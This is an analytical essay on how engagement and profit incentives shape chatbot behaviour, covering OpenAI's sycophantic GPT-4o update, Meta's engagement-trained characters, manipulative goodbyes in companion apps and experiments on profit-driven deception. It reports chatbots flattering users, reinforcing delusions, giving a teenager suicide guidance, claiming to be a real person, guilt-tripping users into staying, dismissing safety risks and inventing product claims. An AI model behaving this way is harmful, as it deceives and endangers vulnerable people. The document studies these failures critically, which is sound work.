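OpenAI began releasing HH to the public on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Many people disliked HH even though it had won its A/B test. In its first account, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, since people may enjoy compliments at first and tire of them within days. The loudest critics may also have differed from the average user, who might have gone on enjoying HH.

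OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help users who tire of flattery, but it will help less with those who don't, because someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may still be entirely satisfied with it a year later.

OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of users to a version from late March that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

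The decisions fall on different sides of the division between what the company wanted and what the model learned:

| Decision | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding thumbs-up ratings | Training-level | OpenAI wanted replies that people found useful. The model learned flattery, which the company's own rules discouraged. |
| Choosing HH by ratings and daily return | Both | Daily return is a rough sign of usefulness and also a business measure. Flattery can raise it without helping anyone. |
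| Launching without a sycophancy test | Training-level | The missing test hid what the model had learned. Managers had nevertheless decided which tests a launch required. |
| Overruling the testers | Both | Managers misread what the ratings showed, and the ratings they trusted were ones the product team wanted to raise. |
| Going back to GG | Company-level | OpenAI knew about the flattery and accepted it for the sake of GG's other strengths. |

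The last row shows that a company-level gap can arise without greed. A programmer was probably better off with GG than with the previous version, and someone prone to delusions was probably worse off. OpenAI traded one person's interest against the other's by keeping one default model for everybody.

### Did OpenAI want a flattering chatbot?

OpenAI's written rules suggest that it did not want a sycophantic model. The Model Spec in force at the time said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune noted during the rollback. A company that wanted sycophancy would be very unlikely to publish a rule against it and then break that rule so conspicuously.

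The update was making OpenAI look ridiculous, so even a company that cared only about popularity would have withdrawn it. The withdrawal is therefore limited evidence that OpenAI cared about anything else. Its release in August of a much less flattering model, which many users disliked, is stronger evidence.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected because the company had until then judged its work by whether the research impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. According to the article that Low reprinted, people who worked on GPT-4o also told the Journal that user signals had markedly increased the number of daily users, and one described the increase as a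 "wow" bump. Managers therefore had a commercial reason to like whatever those signals produced.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The remark stems from a 2020 debate about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends. Krueger had tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger's account shows that people at the company understood the general danger years before HH, but not that anyone in April 2025 expected this particular model to hurt people.

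OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that return visits are a sign of usefulness. This argument has force, because people abandon tools that fail them, and a count of return visits can reveal failures that users are too polite to report in ratings. OpenAI also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and in August 2025 it began to suggest breaks during long sessions. A company that only wanted to maximise time on screen would not suggest breaks. Some of HH's advantage in the A/B test may also have come from better answers.

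The A/B test didn't separate healthy return visits from unhealthy ones, so whether the visits were healthy played no part in the launch decision. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people through a month of daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use does damage, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it was a good reason not to take a rise in daily use as proof that users were doing well.

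The most likely interpretation is that OpenAI wanted the return visits that flattery helped produce but not the flattery itself, and that in April it had no test to measure how many of those visits came from flattery.

### Which injuries could HH have caused?

Everybody had access to HH for about four days, and that limits what anyone can blame on it.

The first signs of trouble came in March, before HH launched, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide the same month. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, near the end, gave him practical instructions. According to his parents' lawsuit, he died on 11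 April, two weeks before HH launched, so any contribution from ChatGPT must have come from GG or an earlier version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Many people used the chatbot for hours every day through the spring and summer, but HH was available for only a few days of that period. It may have made some of them worse during those days, but confirming this would require dated transcripts.

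According to the Russian news site The Insider, citing a New York Times report, a 31-year-old programmer with severe epilepsy died in February 2026 after ChatGPT had helped her plan to stop her medication and hide this from her doctor. She was using GPT-4o, nine months after OpenAI had withdrawn the HH update. If the chatbot contributed to her death, the relevant decision was to keep offering GPT-4o, which OpenAI did when it knew far more about the model's dangers.

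HH is still useful evidence in the earlier and later cases because it shows how OpenAI trained its models, chose between them and handled a warning. Several versions of GPT-4o came out of much the same process, though only HH was absurd enough for the public to notice.

GPT-4o may also have saved lives. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* includes the case of Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. Such stories and the reported injuries don't show the model's overall effect, because people rarely report uneventful conversations.

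OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the total number of people is smaller than the sum of the three.

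These estimates are rough. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points for psychosis and mania, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The detector will also miss people who hide their symptoms. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. The estimates also date from after HH and count people in distress whatever the cause, including many who would have been ill without a chatbot. Still, they show how many vulnerable people a change to ChatGPT can reach, and how small a share of an A/B test's results those people make up.

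### A less flattering model and a new growth target

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and added to its training the sycophancy measurement that the April update had lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

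OpenAI was still selling a chatbot when it cut sycophancy by about two-thirds, largely by changing what it rewarded. This is strong evidence that the behaviour was not an unavoidable result of the business. However, a sycophancy score is another proxy, and it may miss subtler flattery, much as the filter missed the simulated booking chatbot's subtler tactics. OpenAI also continued to learn from its users. It continuously trains GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model should answer a question, on signals such as which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

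Outside tests, like the company's own score, suggest an improvement. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. The lab could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, so those models may have behaved differently in the app most people used.

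Many users hated the change to GPT-5, which they found cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Whatever OpenAI had intended when it trained GPT-4o, it was now offering the model knowing that it could be too agreeable and had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That moved much of the remaining problem from the training-level gap to the company-level one. But the subscribers were adults asking for something they valued, and OpenAI could reasonably give their wishes some weight.

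In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This target cannot have influenced the launch of HH six months earlier, but it shows that OpenAI still treated daily use as a goal after that episode. By then the company was also measuring some of the harm. The same month, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests give "healthy engagement" a definite meaning that it lacked in April, because they distinguish ordinary use from attachment at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations.

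In December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. His memo asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. According to the Journal article in Low, Altman thought that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. A spokeswoman said OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. That may well be right, because a signal that does damage unchecked can be useful alongside a sycophancy score and a test that can stop a launch. Whether the balance holds depends on which OpenAI puts first when user feedback and the safety checks conflict. The Decoder relays a report by the news site The Information that growth targets were beginning to influence the final stages of training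 at OpenAI, with the aim of getting users to log in daily, and that some employees objected.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from its users had shaped the personality of newer versions, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. GPT-4o had helped OpenAI grow, so its retirement is some evidence that OpenAI could put safety ahead of popularity, at least once few people still used the model.

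The Wall Street Journal found that ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By October 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. By then, OpenAI had consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. The test also covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where flattery is easier to miss than in a crisis.

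In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but a long conversation gives a model many chances to fail. If failures were independent, a twenty-reply conversation would have an 18% chance of containing at least one failure at the newer rate, and a 95% chance at the older rate.

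## Meta's social chatbots, trained for engagement

OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT by the time people spend on it, so outsiders have to infer what the company wanted from memos and launch decisions. For one Meta product, the developers have published their goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers trained 15 versions of a model between March 2024 and March 2025 to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. The model writes the replies of AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Many users want company, entertainment or romance from these characters, so there is often no correct answer to check a reply against.

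### One development cycle

The engineers cannot score a single reply by engagement, just as the invented company could not score one by weekly visits, so they build proxies for engagement and update them with every version.

Each cycle begins with users' conversations with the latest version. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and balances the rest so that no character supplies more than 3%. Trained annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then pick the more engaging of two possible replies. Some also chat with the characters and choose between two replies at every turn.

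These choices train a reward model, which learns by making the following number as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

Here r is the score the reward model gives a reply, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO. Applying σ to the first reply's score minus the second's gives the estimated probability that an annotator would choose the first reply. If the first reply scores one point higher, that probability is 73%. The loss is largest when the reward model gave a much higher score to the reply the annotator rejected.

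One smaller model estimates the probability that the user will send another message within ten minutes, and another estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. The team also tried predicting love hearts, thumbs-down ratings and written comments, but in the end used only the first two models.

Next, existing models write several replies to each sampled message, and the predictions of user behaviour help rank them. The engineers keep the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold, and train the new version to imitate it. They then do a short round of training to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Finally, the team runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users on the new version and another 10% on the current one.

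The team also used A/B tests to compare training recipes, and one test is good evidence that the training itself changes how much people use the product. It compared two models that started from the same point, one then trained on messages users had sent to the latest version and the other on older messages. The model trained on the newer messages had 10.6% higher depth of engagement and 1.6% higher breadth.

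### Breadth, depth and eight public versions

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much the active ones use them:

breadth = average, over everyone in the group, of days active ÷ days in the test

depth = total use ÷ number of people who used the characters at all

Nie and colleagues do not say exactly what counts as "use", but they give messages sent as an example. Suppose that in a group of four people, one is active on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another is active on three days and sends 20, and two never open the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 36%, and depth is 90 ÷ 2, or 45 messages. If the second person stopped using the app, breadth would fall to 25% but depth would rise to 70 messages, so a company that tracked only depth could mistake the loss of a casual user for progress.

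Meta launched the product publicly in July 2024 and tested eight more versions on its users. The win rates in the last two columns show how often the reward model scored a new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' messages | Win rate, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
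| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions raised engagement on both measures. The figures in its appendix show that seven raised depth and seven raised breadth, but only six raised both, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. That drop was too small to distinguish from chance, as were several of the smaller gains.

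If every effect had lasted, the eight results would multiply to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. These totals are probably too high. People may use a new version more in its first week because it is new, and Nie and colleagues say that model updates do not account for all the growth they saw.

### How version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' messages and the lowest on messages from Meta's internal testing. When real people used it, breadth hardly changed and depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned to score well on the kind of user messages used to train the reward model, in ways that did not carry over to live conversations. They also mention excessive emoji, although in their appendix the share of replies with an emoji rises only from 15.9% to 16.7%.

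Some arithmetic helps to explain why a very high win rate is a bad sign. Let p be the share of messages to which the new version gives the better reply, as annotators would judge it, and let a be the share of comparisons in which the reward model agrees with annotators. If the reward model's errors are random, then

win rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

A reward model trained on data up to a week before version 12's release agreed with annotators in about 72% of comparisons drawn from existing conversations. If its errors were random, version 12 would have needed to give the better reply 97% of the time to reach a win rate of 70.7%. Before the public launch, people comparing successive versions had preferred the newer one only 50% to 53% of the time. The exact figure of 97% means little, because real errors are not random and large differences are easier to judge. But version 12 had very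 probably learned to give replies that the reward model overrated.

The team then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a wide gap between the rates on users' messages and on internal ones should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' messages and produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. The 65% ceiling is a rule of thumb based largely on one failure. The gap may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for every other version.

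### Engagement at the user's expense

Meta caught the problem with version 12 because the A/B test measured engagement, which the company wanted. The reward model's score was a proxy for engagement, and the score rose while engagement fell. This was a training-level gap, and the engineers had a strong incentive to close it.

A model that raises engagement by making somebody's life worse sets off no such alarm. Suppose the second person in the group of four is the lonely man from the invented case. A new version talks him out of seeing his friends, and he now chats on all seven days and sends 50 messages instead of 20. Breadth rises from 36% to 50% and depth from 45 messages to 60, so the new version succeeds on both measures. The 65% ceiling doesn't protect him either, because it only guards against replies that the reward model overrates as engaging, and these replies do engage him.

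Meta would have to measure something other than engagement to notice him. Nie and colleagues track many other things, including reply length, needless refusals, preachy tone, and whether a character keeps to its description. They don't measure dependence, distress or well-being, though the paper lists well-being among the themes of conversations on the product. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. This could be welcome warmth or sycophancy, and the paper has no test to distinguish them.

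The product has serious safety filters. Classifiers check every character when a user creates or changes it, and the system rejects any that break a required rule. People review doubtful characters and those that users report. The system also blocks unsafe messages and replies during conversations, and Meta releases a new model only after it passes automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such filters are good at catching obviously dangerous replies, but they would very likely pass one that tells a lonely man he can always talk to the chatbot instead, because its harm depends on who he is and on what happens over the following months.

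The paper documents no harm to users, and many of the gains may have come from a better product. Breadth rose by 1.7% when characters could draw pictures on request. Needless refusals of users' messages fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the appendix. The engineers also fixed a fault that made characters answer in English when people wrote in Hindi.

The team was also wary of flattery. It found that users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common. Another Meta chatbot had learned from much the same pattern to keep saying goodbye. The engineers therefore kept the thumbs-up and continuation predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies. This probably made the chatbot less sycophantic, though the stated reason was that a model could game the predictions.

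### Rules that people at Meta approved

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published two stories about an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. Both stories appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and was written for the staff and contractors who build and train the chatbots. Its rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, the company removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

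People had permitted such replies in writing, so no theory of training is needed to explain how the replies got past the company's limits. But permitting a reply is weaker than instructing a chatbot to give it. According to the document, an acceptable reply need not be an ideal one, and a rule that allows flirting does not explain why a chatbot flirts with someone who never asked it to.

That happened to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been declining mentally since a stroke. He exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created. According to Horwitz, who drew on the full transcript, Wongbandue never said he wanted romantic role play. The chatbot flirted with him anyway, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and died three days later.

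People at Meta had created Billie, and the company's rules did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. The flirting is harder to attribute, because it might have come from Billie's written instructions, from training on replies that people found engaging, or from both. Four months later, a Reuters reporter tried several of Meta's characters, and they too routinely offered themselves as love interests. This suggests a common cause, but it could be either shared training or instructions given to all of them.

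Written rules can also widen the range of behaviour a chatbot can learn in training. If the rules let contractors treat a flirtatious reply to a confused man as acceptable, it can stay in the training data, and annotators looking for the more engaging reply may well choose it. The company has then permitted behaviour it didn't ask for, while rewarding something close to it.

Some evidence points to pressure from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two people told Horwitz that he had complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In them, employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. According to other messages in the state's filing, he wanted to block explicit conversations for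 younger teenagers. The filing cites no documents written by Zuckerberg himself, and Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. The company has since closed its AI characters to teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

### Replies to a goodbye

With other companies, outsiders can examine only the chatbot's replies. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six apps that offer an artificial friend, partner or supporter. On each app, GPT-4o played the user 200 times, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two people checked the replies to the goodbyes for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something still to tell, or pretending to grab the user's arm.

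On five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Replika and Character.AI were in between, at 31% and 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, gave no manipulative answers.

These tactics prolong conversations. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked for fifteen minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had built, and then said goodbye. Those whose chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 for those who received a plain farewell. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained much of this effect. The researchers also analysed conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

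A company that measured depth by messages sent would count extra messages like these. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people a single farewell and asked how likely it was, on a scale of 0 to 100, to make them give up the app. The average answer was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the one that grabbed the user's arm and 43 for the hint of one more thing. A company that tracked engagement for long enough might therefore remove the grabbing, much as Meta corrected version 12. It would have no such reason to remove the hint, which kept people talking without making them more likely to leave.

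It is unclear whether anyone designed these replies. A developer may have instructed the model to keep people talking, or the model may have learned to do so from training on users' reactions. A reward for getting another message within ten minutes seems especially likely to teach this, because replies that hook the user earn the reward. A language model may also produce pleading replies because its training text included many love stories. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, many of them made by users, and a character written as a jealous girlfriend will respond jealously when the user says goodbye.

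De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulation by Flourish, and they take this as support for the idea that an app's purpose influences its behaviour. The result does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its instructions and training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of purpose. The researchers leave open whether the manipulation in the other apps comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is.

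### Records that would settle it

The companies could answer most of this from their own files. The easiest test would be to delete any line in the system message about keeping users engaged, send the same 200 goodbyes again and see whether the pleading stops. If it does, a written instruction caused it, and the edit history would probably show who wrote that instruction and when.

If the pleading continued, they would need saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training. Suppose the copy from before any training on engagement responds manipulatively to 5% of goodbyes, and the later copy to 30%. That stage then added 25 percentage points, and testing 200 goodbyes per copy is enough to detect a change that large. If both copies did it 30% of the time, the habit came from an earlier stage, perhaps from the original training text. As a further check, engineers could give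 the reward model pairs of farewells, one plain and one that tries to keep the user talking, and see which scores higher.

Test results and staff messages would show what people knew. If an A/B test revealed a jump in messages after goodbyes, and a manager read the transcripts and released the version anyway, then the company chose to keep a behaviour the model had learned. Emails such as those in the New Mexico filing can establish that kind of decision, but determining how much of the behaviour training produced requires the saved models and reward scores.

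The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, generate replies, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. The answers should help, but a company's description of its training can't replace rerunning the old models.

Some of the evidence is about to be sold. Character.AI, which faces lawsuits over alleged harm to young users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the company plans to sell its app, models and adult users' chat histories to a newly formed firm for more than $32 million. A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data, which protects the children's privacy but may make it harder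 to find out later what the chatbots said to them. A coalition of states has objected that the contract doesn't require the buyer to honour privacy policies or requests to delete data. Any order that protects those users will also have to preserve enough of the record, under strict control, for a court to test how the models came to behave as they did.

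## Experiments that set a model to sell, persuade or maximise profit

Researchers without a company's saved models can build a small version of its set-up and change one part at a time. Several have given a model a commercial goal, or something close to one, which Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy patients lacked.

A company can give a model such a goal by writing it into the system message or by training the model on a measure of commercial success, such as sales. An instruction does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can see the system message can read the goal, and deleting the line removes it. But an instruction can only draw on what the model has already learned, and its effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond to such words. Training on commercial success changes the weights, so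 it can build up tactics that nobody described or thought of, and these may remain when the system message no longer mentions money.

### Telling a model to maximise profit

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So studied the effect of instructions alone. Eight reasoning models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of household cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one internal document with an ambiguous warning sign. In the first document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the threshold for telling the board. In the second, near-misses clustered on one shift, and a manager attributed this to the shift's good reporting culture. In the third, an eye-irritation score for a bathroom cleaner was on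 the boundary between two hazard classes.

In the control condition, the models received only their role and the company's policies. In the main test condition, they also received a short paragraph that made profitability their primary objective. It included an instruction to avoid both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks, but no instruction to play down danger. Compared with the control condition, the share of responses that accepted the reassuring explanation rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board about the problem fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. A third condition, which spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake, had a slightly smaller effect. The experiment had 3,600 trials in total.

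Perhaps any firm statement of priorities would have done the same. To check, So ran a follow-up on four models, varying only the objective. A profit objective raised the share of risk-dismissing responses by 8.3 points, while a safety objective changed it by 0.6. With 360 trials per objective, chance alone would typically move these figures by about three points, so the contrast is probably real. But "profit plus safety" shifted the share by 6.4 points, so adding safety to the goal did not clearly help, and even a bland request for sound business judgment shifted it by 7.2. The safety objective also did not make the models more cautious than they were with no objective, perhaps because the company policies already asked for worrying safety trends to go to the board.

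The averages combine very different results for individual models. The shift was 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. All of them read the same paragraph, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them. Even when an experiment varies only the instruction, the results therefore depend on both the goal and the models' earlier training.

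The company-level gap does not account for the whole effect either. The invented company's directors would presumably want to know about accidents that could end in an expensive lawsuit. "Maximise profitability" is a proxy for what they want, and some of the models served it badly. Almost all the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but the share that used money as a reason to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

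Three judge models scored the responses. Two people checked a sample of 100 responses and agreed with the judges about as often as with each other. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judges barely changed the result. The effect disappears when the danger is obvious, because every model then alerts the board.

An explicit instruction to sell can have a much larger effect, and on real people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored behind the scenes. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Most of these people noticed no bias. The experiment involved no training, so a company would need only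 a few sentences in a system message to get this result, and those sentences would be strong evidence of its intent.

### Training on the approval of customers, voters and followers

A model trained to sell can learn to deceive without being asked to, if deception wins sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two competing messages and chose which product to buy, candidate to support or post to like.

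The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it, and the losing message is thrown away. The second method, text feedback, adds another task. The model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages, which can show it why one of them won. For a sales pitch, training makes this number as small as possible:

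loss = −log P(winning pitch) − Σ log P(comment by audience member i)

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and the sum runs over all 20 members of the audience. Neither part of the formula measures whether the pitch is true.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged before and after training.

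| Setting and harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen, flagged | Llama win rate | Llama, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
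| Social media: encouraging harmful acts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across the two training methods. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training with either method.

The rise occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The experiments didn't include a version without the instruction to be truthful, so it may still have prevented some deception.

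The headline percentages make the effect look larger than it is. El and Zou report a 39.6% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, but in a test set of 1,024 products that means a rise from about nine flagged pitches to thirteen, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. Llama's fall from about 80 such posts to 57 is also large enough to take seriously. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run that gained 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

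As with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, false alarms could account for much of such a low rate. One wrong flag per hundred honest pitches would be enough to produce Qwen's original 0.9%. People checked only 20 examples for each kind of harm, far too few to rule this out. They also found that the judge had missed four of the ten examples they considered encouragement of harmful acts. These errors need not create a false increase, because they would affect the figures both before and after training, but a livelier style after training could trigger more false alarms.

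The results also depend on the audience. The first audience came from a collection of characters that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced it with plain profiles of age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, training still improved the win rates. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly. Training for approval seems to teach a model whatever its audience rewards, which does not always involve lying.

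Real people preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 choices between product descriptions, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, but not that the false claims were what persuaded them.

### A prosecutor rewarded for persuading the jury

A sales pitch is hard to check because the model may know things about the product that the description leaves out. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by using historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a numbered list of evidence. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief:

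reward = belief in guilt at the end − belief in guilt at the start

There was also a small bonus for using the right format.

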